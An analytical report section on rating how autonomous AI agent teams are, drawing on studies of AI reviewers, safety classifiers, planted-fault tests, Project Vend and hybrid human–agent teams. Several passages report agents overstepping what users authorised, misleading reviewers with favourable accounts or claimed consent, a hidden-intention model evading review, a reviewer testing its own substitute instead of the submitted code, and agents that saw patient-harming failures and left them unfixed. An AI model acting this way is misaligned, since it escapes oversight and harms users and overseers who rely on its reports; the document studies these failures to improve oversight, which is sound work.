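Reviewer load shows whether careful approval is possible. The engineer in arrangement A makes 410 decisions a week, or 82 per working day. In a 40-hour week with no other duties, that leaves just under six minutes per decision. The Bashi AI accounts typically gave six or seven approvals on days when they gave any, and one engineer was already leaving the line-by-line reading to agents. In arrangement B, the engineer makes about three decisions a day.

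If the tests show that an approver rarely stops planted errors in one kind of action, the rater shouldn't count that person's approvals of such actions as human decisions. No published catch rate separates a decision from a reflexive approval, so the rater has to choose a threshold and report it. If the engineer in arrangement A caught only one of 20 faulty merges but examined releases carefully, A's count of human decisions would fall from 410 to 10 a week. That is fewer than the 16 in arrangement B, although A had looked much more closely supervised.

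### Autonomy and safety

If the company replaces an attentive human approver with an AI reviewer, the collective becomes more autonomous because people decide less. It may also become safer. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers alone would have let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the automatic check alone would have let through 116. Autonomy and safety can increase together because an autonomy rating describes how much people decide, while a safety rating describes how much harm is likely.

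Even if a company can measure harm directly, it still has reasons to rate autonomy. An experiment can measure only the harms its designers thought to include. A single automatic check may also make the same mistake in every session until someone notices, whereas a thousand people make different mistakes. The autonomy rating shows how likely a person is to be in a position to notice. The company can also use the rating to answer when a customer or regulator asks who made a decision, which it couldn't do with a low accident rate.

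The two ratings are more useful together for deciding where to keep people. If an AI reviewer catches more errors than a person on some class of routine, reversible actions, the company can accept greater autonomy there and use the person's time elsewhere. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it advises users of auto mode to still review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers rely on.

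## Testing whether the agents' reviews restrain one another

In arrangement B, the AI reviewer settles 394 of the week's 400 merges by itself. As the relabelling argument showed, the quality of its reviews doesn't affect the collective rating. But faulty changes may reach customers if the reviews are poor, so the rater should report a separate finding on how well internal oversight works. Four tests help to show whether a reviewing agent restrains the agents it reviews:

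- It can block their actions, and not only comment on them.
- It sees evidence that the author of the work did not select.
- It makes different errors from the author.
- It catches planted faults at a known rate.

### The case for agent review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people no longer need to review every change to software. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews. An agent can read the full file, the tests and the code's history together, and fix a fault as soon as it finds one. Monperrus also expects people to approve AI-written code simply because it looks right and passes its tests. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports that worry, since an automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for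 which a named person is legally accountable.

*The End of Code Review* contains no new data, but stronger evidence for agent review appeared four months later. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. They asked agents to review the changes without telling them that there was a bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

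The researchers drew half of these bugs from those that human reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed, so the human detection rate of 50% only reflects the sampling. Opus 5's detection of 64.2% of the bugs that humans had missed is more informative. Agents' detection fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the change itself and a reviewer therefore needed to know more about the project.

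Agent review can evidently catch many faults that people miss, but a rater still has to find out whether the reviewer in a particular collective does.

### Power to block

A reviewer that can only comment leaves the decision to the agent it is reviewing. Yang and colleagues scored comments, so their 71.9% is how often an agent pointed out a bug, and whoever wrote the change could have ignored the comment. In arrangement B, the reviewer can block a change from entering the shared code.

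A reviewer may have different powers at different points. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks both the task an agent delegates to a subagent and the results the subagent returns. According to Anthropic, the classifier can block the delegation but can only attach a warning to the results. The oversight map should therefore show the classifier's powers separately for each check.

An agent with the power to block may also use it badly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

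Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item.

The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suggests this may have been in spite of the chief executive. It gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also helped, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so it's not possible to separate the effect of any one change from the others.

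A rater can check the power to block in a test copy of the system, like any other arrow on the oversight map, but should also look for other ways to cause the loss that blocking is meant to prevent. In the shop, a rater who counted only discounts would have missed the refunds.

### Evidence the author did not select

An agent can mislead its reviewer by describing its own work favorably or by claiming that the user has already agreed to an action. To prevent this, Anthropic shows auto mode's classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

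Hiding material also has drawbacks. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer evidently needs the original request, and it should get it from the user rather than from a summary by the agent under review.

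Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in code-reviewing agents, which sometimes trusted misleading comments in the code or a misleading description of the change.

The author can also influence the evidence by choosing what to submit. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could make its request to Auto-review look harmless or do something inside Codex's sandbox that Auto-review never checks.

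Even a reviewer with full access may not examine the author's work properly. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 small programs and had permission to run them. It used commands in 171 cases but ran the original program in only one. In 168 cases, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, which could not show whether the original worked.

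In arrangement B, the reviewer should receive the engineer's goal directly, along with the complete change, and run the tests itself. The rater can check the reviewer's logs to confirm that it tested the version the coder submitted.

### Errors in common

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of faults, and that r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

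p² + r·p(1−p).

The first term is the value expected if the misses were independent. The second is the covariance, the amount added because the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, p is 0.1 and the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

With independent reviewers, only ten of every 1,000 faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 55 would.

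The same reasoning applies to an author and its reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses the chance that a flaw escapes as the author's rate of making flaws multiplied by the reviewer's rate of missing them, plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the author tends to make mistakes in the same situations in which the reviewer tends to miss them. Two agents that run on the same model or learned from the same data may well have this problem.

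The paper proposes measuring independence by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. For example, a reviewer that missed 30% of the author's flaws but only 10% of independent ones would have a ratio of 3. This ratio is different from the correlation r, which can't exceed 1. The paper recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of flaw and measuring again whenever the author's or reviewer's model changes.

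*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no measurements of its own. The ratio could exceed 1 even if the reviewer had nothing in common with the author. An author that checks its work will already have removed its most obvious flaws, so those that remain may be hard for any reviewer to find. To check for this, a rater can give the same two sets of flaws to a reviewer that runs on a different model. If that reviewer's ratio is just as high, the difficulty of the flaws is a likelier explanation than a blind spot specific to the author's model.

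Research on models' errors gives reason to expect some correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. The agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so it isn't a value of r. The results do suggest that using a reviewer from another company won't guarantee independence.

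More recent work on programming supports the same conclusion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from five models by majority vote. The vote made the result more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it could have been if the programs' errors had been independent.

Models may also favor their own output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognized their own text and scored it more highly than human graders did. Kim and colleagues found a related bias in models used as judges. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer too. An AI reviewer could approve another agent's mistakes for the same reason, even without recognizing who wrote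 them.

Using a different model for the reviewer sometimes helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the outside model may have been a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude.

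The benefit of a review also depends on how much the author has already checked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and Codex each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite outcomes. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find, whereas Codex had more to gain from a review.

In Project Vend, two agents made the same error. An employee asked one of them, Claudius, to agree on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Neither Claudius nor the other agent, Seymour, saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, although a different model might not have known about the law either.

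Monperrus acknowledges that a model may fail to notice the kind of security flaw it tends to write. To catch more defects, the paper suggests requiring several agents to agree, perhaps with different models. Under the formula, the value of this depends on how correlated their misses are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* prefers conventional software tools where they exist, such as a program that detects memory errors, because they don't share a model's assumptions. These tools detect only the faults they were built to find, so the company would still need a reviewer for the rest.

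### Planted faults

As with human approvers, the rater needs to know how many planted faults a reviewer catches and how much good work it refuses. The table lists published results for reviewers of agents' actions and of code.

| Reviewer | Faults tested | Faults caught | Good work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
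| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% of ordinary actions |
| Coding agent with permission to run code | 157 small programs with bugs | 100% | 18.2% of 143 correct programs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Bugs in 1,000 open-source changes | 71.9% | Not measured |

Trębacz and colleagues got the 90.3% figure for Auto-review by testing it on artificial cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. They created these cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's ordinary use. This gave them a wider range of cases, but the result may not carry over to the mistakes agents make in practice.

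Auto mode's result comes from real mistakes, but only 52 of them, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" (the proposed change) as permission to overwrite the code's history.

Results for finished code are much less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models judge code that agents had written for realistic programming requests. Each model judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to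 58% of the correct code.

Agents found 71.9% of bugs in Yang and colleagues' study but barely beat guessing in Cuadron and Gupta's. One reason may be that the agents who wrote the faulty code in Cuadron and Gupta's study had tested it and believed it was finished, so the easier mistakes were probably gone. The tasks also differed. Yang and colleagues gave credit for a comment that identified the bug and did not penalize false alarms. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to accept or reject the code, as the reviewer in arrangement B does with each merge. Cuadron and Gupta's result is therefore the better guide to that arrangement, although they tested only Python projects, many of them small.

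Subtracting the share of good work refused from the share of faults caught gives a simple combined score. A reviewer that decides at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Auto mode scores about 0.83, whereas none of Cuadron and Gupta's ten reviewers scored above 0.15. Judging whether an action is dangerous may be easier than judging whether code is correct, so a high score on one shouldn't count as evidence about the other.

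Information from outside the group can help where another agent's opinion does not. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents completed 51% of the sequences on their own, and 59% when they learned from an outside check that a request had failed and could try one repair. A reviewer that can run reliable tests written by someone else may therefore be more useful than one that only reads the code.

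The rater can plant more faults for an AI reviewer than for a person, because software doesn't get tired and the tests can run in a copy of the system. For arrangement B, the rater might use 100 faults written by the engineer, 100 past mistakes by the coders that people found later, and 200 correct changes. If the reviewer missed 12 of the engineer's faults and 36 of the coders' mistakes, the ratio from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would be 3. Testing with only the engineer's faults would have greatly overstated how well the reviewer catches the coders' mistakes. The rater should also keep the faults secret and replace them regularly, so that nobody can tune the reviewer to pass.

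### Faults that fall between the agents

Reviews of separate pieces can miss a fault in the finished product. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, for each of five Claude models. In each task, a safety goal conflicted with a business goal, and the agents couldn't fully meet both.

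One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The other task was to build a news recommender that would show almost no misinformation but still attract five million views. Most of the popular articles were misinformation.

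Each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders couldn't message one another. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent on each safety goal.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
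| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A rater therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of its members alone, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled software, noticed that it was failing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than a single agent did. Some agents noticed a problem but said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing or did nothing.

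Across the five models, the average sepsis gap shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. On the recommender, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains little of that gap. The adjustment can't prove what caused the sepsis gap, because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them.

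The researchers then required each coder to get a reviewer's approval before it could finish its part. In different versions, each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat in the sepsis task with two of the models but was also unreliable. Making every coder responsible for safety, or having coders report concerns to the manager, didn't reliably work either.

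In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points on average, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. The specification seems to have made the agents decide more cautiously but not test more. On the recommender task, combining the two changes brought the team's score to within a few points of the single agent's for every model except Opus 4.6.

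Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, though the gap was smaller for most of the newer models. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised them further. All the agents in the study and the judge that scored the proposals ran on Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

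A safety lead may improve the finding on internal oversight without changing the collective rating. In arrangement B, the reviewer checks one merge at a time, so the rater should also plant faults that appear only when two coders' changes run together. The rater can then check the logs to see whether any agent tested the combined code, and whether an agent that found the fault fixed it or left it for another agent.

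## Rating teams that have human members

In arrangements A and B, the only person works outside the collective. A hybrid team also has human members, who may review an agent's work and later carry out an agent's instructions. The rater has to work out which of these members' choices count as human decisions.

Suppose the software company adopts arrangement C, which is the same as B except that a second human engineer, the colleague, reviews 100 of the 400 weekly merges in place of the AI reviewer. The planner agent assigns these reviews and can reassign any of them to the AI reviewer until the change is merged. The company could truthfully tell a buyer that a person reviews a quarter of the changes, but that person's refusal might not stop any of them.

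### Five places for a person

| Place | What the person does | Example at the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Sets goals and limits, and may change them during the work | The engineer gives the planner its weekly goal |
| Approver | Decides whether an action goes ahead | The engineer approves releases |
| Peer reviewer | Examines other members' work, as AI reviewers do | The colleague reviews merges |
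| Consulted specialist | Answers a question when an agent asks | A lawyer tells the planner what a software license allows |
| Worker | Carries out tasks that an agent assigns | A tester tries the program on an old phone |

One person can fill several of these roles. A specialist's answer counts as a human decision only if the agents have to follow it. An agent that consults a lawyer could go ahead without an answer, whereas escalating to the lawyer means waiting for the answer and following it.

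*Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides people's roles differently. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor sets limits on what agents may do alone, watches the agents and can halt them. An accountable owner decides what the system is for and answers for the results, even when no one is watching the agents. This division helps in assigning duties, but it puts approving an action and performing it in the same role. A rating has to separate them, because someone who performs a task that an agent chose may have decided nothing about it.

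### When an agent directs people

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, has since opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an AI agent, Luna, in charge. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day about prices, stock, suppliers and staff schedules, and that "most happen without human input". When a tool breaks or Luna is unsure about strategy, it asks "the Board". This is Luna's own account, so a rater would need to check it against logs that separate human decisions from AI ones, which a reader on the forum Hacker News had already requested.

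Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves. One attendant, Felix Johnson, told Moneywise, "I mean, an AI hired me." According to Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the company's AI-run businesses have zero human "decision-makers", although Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay.

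That description is too strong, at least for dismissals. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker kept arriving late. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Because people started the process and made the final choice, the dismissal counts as a human decision, though a new shift or a higher price probably doesn't.

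If the post is accurate, the shop fits level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because Luna acts alone and turns to people when it gets stuck. The attendants don't change this. If Andon Labs replaced them with robots that followed the same instructions, Luna would still choose the stock, prices and opening hours. Having human members doesn't by itself lower a collective's rating, which depends on what people decide about the agents' actions, because people can carry out an agent's instructions without making any such decision.

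The rater should not count the work that people do themselves as either agents' actions or human decisions. An attendant makes hundreds of small choices a day, such as how to greet a customer. If these counted as human decisions, a company could lower its collective's rating by hiring more staff, even if none of them had any say over the agents.

Unlike a robot, a worker can refuse a task, and an attendant who refused to sell something dangerous could prevent harm. But a refusal stops the task only if the agent can't find someone else, which is becoming easy to do. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where agents can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, and book them without another person's involvement. The platform advertised 539,000 registered workers in February 2026.

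Workers may also not know what they are helping with. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that filters on such marketplaces must check combinations of steps that each look harmless. Similarly, a worker who collects a parcel and another who delivers it may have no reason to object, even if the whole plan would alarm them.

### Four questions about each person

To find out whether a person's choices count, the rater can ask four questions:

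1. Can this person stop the action?
2. Can the agents route around them?
3. Do they have independent information?
4. Who can remove or reassign them?

The rater first asks whether the person can stop the agents' action, not only refuse to take part in it. For example, an attendant may be able to refuse to unpack a delivery of tinned seafood but unable to cancel the order. The rater can test this by asking the person to halt a harmless action and timing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular drills of this kind, because a halt that takes an hour is too slow to prevent harm that happens within a minute.

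Agents route around a person when they take the same action without that person's agreement. They might give the decision to someone else, use a different tool or wait for a deadline after which the software approves the action automatically. In arrangement C, the rater could ask the colleague to refuse a harmless change and then check whether it enters the shared code anyway.

A person has independent information if they can form a view without relying on the agents' account. Like the AI reviewer, the colleague needs the engineer's original goal and the full change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, since someone who reads the machine's first may adopt its assumptions. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with indirect support from earlier experiments, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow, and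 a rater can easily check how many decisions have such a record.

The fourth question helps the rater judge whether the other answers are likely to last. An agent that can remove a person can still bypass them, though more slowly, whereas the person's place doesn't depend on the agents if only a human manager can remove them. The rater should also ask who controls the person's workload. A planner that can't reassign any reviews could still send all 100 on Friday afternoon, when approval fatigue would have much the same effect as reassigning them.

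A person's choices count as human decisions only if that person can stop the action and the agents can't bypass them. Someone with poor information can still stop an action but is less likely to judge it carefully, so the rater should plant errors and see whether the person catches them. The table applies the questions to several people.

| Person | Can stop the action? | Can agents route around them? | Independent information? | Who can remove or reassign them? | Do their choices count? |
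|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approving releases | Yes | No | Yes, if they examine the release itself | Human managers | Yes |
| Colleague reviewing merges in C | Only until the planner reassigns the review | Yes | Yes, if they read the code first | The planner | No |
| Lawyer whose advice the planner may ignore | No | Yes | Yes | Human managers | No |
| Attendant at Andon Market | Only their own part | Probably, by asking the other attendant | Yes, they can see the shop | Luna sets shifts; people at Andon Labs decide on dismissal | Rarely |
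| Worker booked through a marketplace | Only their own part | Yes, by booking someone else | Often only about their own task | The agent that books them | Rarely |

The attendant may know more than Luna about what is happening in the shop, and the lawyer should know more than the planner about licenses, but neither the attendant nor the lawyer has much control. Their expertise can improve a decision without giving them the power to make it.

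### Counting decisions in arrangement C

If the agents still take 20,000 actions a week and the six escalations concern merges that the AI reviewer handles, the count depends on what happens to the colleague's 100 reviews.

| Weekly count | B | C, counting every human choice | C, counting only choices the agents can't route around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases approved by the engineer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
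| Escalations answered by the engineer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Merges reviewed by the colleague | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total human decisions | 16 | 116 | 16 |
| Human decisions per 1,000 actions | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Actions between human decisions | 1,250 | 172 | 1,250 |

People decide about seven times as often in C as in B if every choice counts, but equally often if only the choices that agents can't bypass count. The autonomy rating should use the lower figure because the planner can respond to a refusal by giving the review to the AI reviewer. The colleague therefore could not have stopped any of the 100 merges if the planner had wanted them to go ahead.

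This may seem harsh if the planner has never reassigned a review, but nothing in the arrangement guarantees that the colleague will keep getting the reviews. If the planner reassigned 80 of them next week to meet a deadline, the higher count would fall from 116 to 36 even though no person chose to reduce human review. The colleague may have read every change carefully and stopped several bad ones, and the company should get credit for that in a description of how it checks its code.

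The answer would be less clear if the planner could reassign only reviews that the colleague hadn't started. Each finished review would then have settled a merge, so it would be fair to count all 116 decisions for that week. The rater should still report that 100 of them depended on the planner's choice to ask.

The same objection applies to the six escalations. The reviewer chooses whether to escalate, so it could avoid the engineer by not escalating. The count of 16 includes these cases because an agent that has escalated must wait for the engineer's answer and can't take the question elsewhere. A stricter count would include only the ten releases, which reach the engineer whatever the agents choose.

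The company could make all 116 decisions count by taking away the planner's power to reassign reviews. It should also have ordinary software choose the 100 merges, at random or by how much damage they could do. Otherwise the planner could give the colleague the 100 least important changes.

### Layered supervision in software teams

In practice, people on software teams seem to be spending less of their time as reviewers. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners and drew on a survey of 50 computer science alumni. They describe a change from relying mainly on code review to "layered supervision", which has three layers:

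- written specifications and instructions that guide the agents beforehand
- automatic checks, such as tests and rules that reject badly structured code
- human oversight of whatever the other layers can't settle.

One software architect estimated that two thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications. Reviewing generated code by hand took three to four times as long as generating it. The architect's team uses three agents to plan and a fourth to rank their proposals, partly to detect when an agent has drifted from the plan. The developers also watch the work step by step and interrupt early.

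In this report's terms, the architect has become more of a director and less of a peer reviewer. The interruptions count as human decisions, but a specification counts as only one, however long it took to write. A team can therefore spend more hours than before supervising its agents and still get a higher autonomy rating, because the agents do more between human decisions.

The interviewees rejected fully autonomous work. One of them, a manager, described a project where AI-generated changes had accumulated for months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature. The same manager couldn't change parts of a system because nobody could trace why they were where they were anymore. Someone in that position may still have the power to approve changes but lacks the information to use it well.

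The study is small, and its participants came from a single alumni network. One of the five interviewees is a co-author. The study shows how some teams organize supervision, but not how common each arrangement is or how well it works. Eight of the 50 survey respondents reported that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain level of autonomy, it becomes impossible to divide responsibility properly among the members of some hybrid teams. They begin with a profile of each AI agent's autonomy in four parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

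- Epistemic autonomy is how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its human supervisor's.
- Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what the supervisor would approve.
- Evaluative autonomy is how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's.
- Social autonomy is how much of the agent's communication it starts by itself.

The formula for executive autonomy is

1 − P(the agent's action is in the approved set).

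An action is in the approved set if the supervisor would choose it with probability above 1/(2n), where n is the number of available actions. With ten available actions, the cutoff is 5%. If 30% of a coder's actions fall outside the approved set, its executive autonomy is 0.3.

The formula for social autonomy is

S / (S + D + 1),

where S is the number of communications the agent starts by itself and D is the number that humans direct. The 1 prevents division by zero. If the planner sends 90 messages on its own initiative and nine on the engineer's instructions, its social autonomy is 90/100, or 0.9.

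This profile measures something different from an autonomy level. Approval in the executive formula is hypothetical, so nobody has to give it. An agent that always did what its supervisor would have done, without ever asking, would have an executive autonomy of 0 but could be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility for an outcome among the humans and AI agents in a team:

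- Attributability: only members whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: no member's share can exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member must have more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1, with nothing left over.

The difficulty arises in loops that contain both humans and agents. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each member responds to the others, so nobody can fully predict the result. C_min is the smallest loop with at least one human and one AI agent, and |C_min| is the number of humans and agents in it, which is 3 in this example.

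Only two parts of the profile enter the theorem. The compound autonomy of an agent is its executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy. Let c be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such mixed loops. The argument then goes like this:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the smallest loop, so only they can bear responsibility for them.
2. Each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − c.
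3. No member's share can exceed 1 − c, so together the shares can't exceed |C_min| × (1 − c).
4. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if c is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga apply it to an invented trading firm with ten people and eight trading agents, whose smallest mixed loop has three members. When c is 0.621, the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379, or 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If c rises to 0.700, they can total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

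Staying below the threshold doesn't ensure that people bear the responsibility, because software can hold shares of it. If the trading loop had one person and two agents, the person's share could be at most 37.9%, even at the lower level of autonomy.

### What the theorem depends on

The proof depends on three modeling assumptions. First, each agent's behavior must be a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what it does on its own, with executive autonomy as the weight on the second part. Second, a member must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it affects that outcome. Third, feedback around a loop must die down until the members settle into a single stable pattern, which rules out teams whose members provoke ever stronger reactions from one another. The first assumption can hold approximately, since small departures from the mixture move the threshold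 only slightly.

The foreseeability axiom is at least as important, and questionable. Suppose the engineer approves a release knowing that it has a 1% chance of deleting customers' data, and it does. Under the axiom, the engineer's share of responsibility can't exceed 1%. Most people would assign much more, because the engineer knowingly took the risk. The paper's proof that a proper division exists below the threshold also assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which it often won't for rare accidents.

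Step 1 is also open to doubt. In arrangement C, the colleague may ask a coder to revise a change and then review it again, which makes a loop of two with a threshold of 0.5. But the engineer, who is outside that loop, can still refuse the release that would carry the change to customers. The engineer can therefore affect whether customers are harmed, and could share the responsibility if they are.

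Loop size also has an odd effect. The threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten, so responsibility supposedly becomes impossible to allocate sooner when one person works closely with one agent than when ten members influence one another in turn. This happens because the theorem sets the same limit on foresight for every member, so a larger loop has more shares to add up. The paper suggests preventing agents from adapting to human reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. At the software company, that would stop a coder from fixing a change after the colleague had pointed out a fault, which seems a serious drawback.

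Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated teams. They explain that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real teams. The profile still has to be measured in working systems.

Even if the theorem holds, it concerns responsibility, not the autonomy rating. It does not apply to a team without mixed loops, whatever the team's level of autonomy. The paper's example of such a team is a government office where officials review the output of four AI systems but give them no feedback in the same round. The theorem also does not apply to a collective in which agents review only one another. A company could therefore avoid the theorem by removing people from its loops, and the collective rating would rise because people decided less.

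The theorem also applies only to dividing responsibility among individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that courts can hold several defendants liable together for a harm that nobody can divide between them, and they suggest assigning responsibility to groups of members similarly. A law that made the software company responsible for everything its team did would avoid the missing tenth, but it wouldn't show which person, if any, had made the decision.

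### Shared control or nobody's decision

When people and agents oversee one another, one can see them as sharing control. The colleague can stop a coder's mistake, and an AI reviewer can catch a fault that the colleague missed. Stolze and Strässle found that no single layer of supervision was sufficient in the teams they studied, and Yang and colleagues' best agent caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. On this view, it would make no sense to give a team a worse rating because its members help one another.

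One can also regard it as the loss of any identifiable human decision. An agent drafts a change, the colleague comments, the agent revises it, and another agent summarizes the new version for the colleague to approve. They have all influenced the result, but perhaps none of them decided that it should go ahead. Something like this happened at Bashi AI, where Manji couldn't always tell afterwards whether a person or an agent had decided.

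Both descriptions can fit the same team, so the rater has to look at how the members' approvals combine. Suppose the colleague and the AI reviewer examine the same 100 merges, and the planner can't reassign them. If each merge needs approval from both, the colleague can stop any of them. All 100 of the colleague's choices therefore count as human decisions, except perhaps those on changes the AI reviewer has already refused, which can't go ahead anyway. The AI reviewer can also stop a change the colleague wants. This limits the colleague but doesn't let the agents act alone, so it doesn't raise the collective rating. The oversight map should still show this power as an arrow from the AI reviewer to the colleague.

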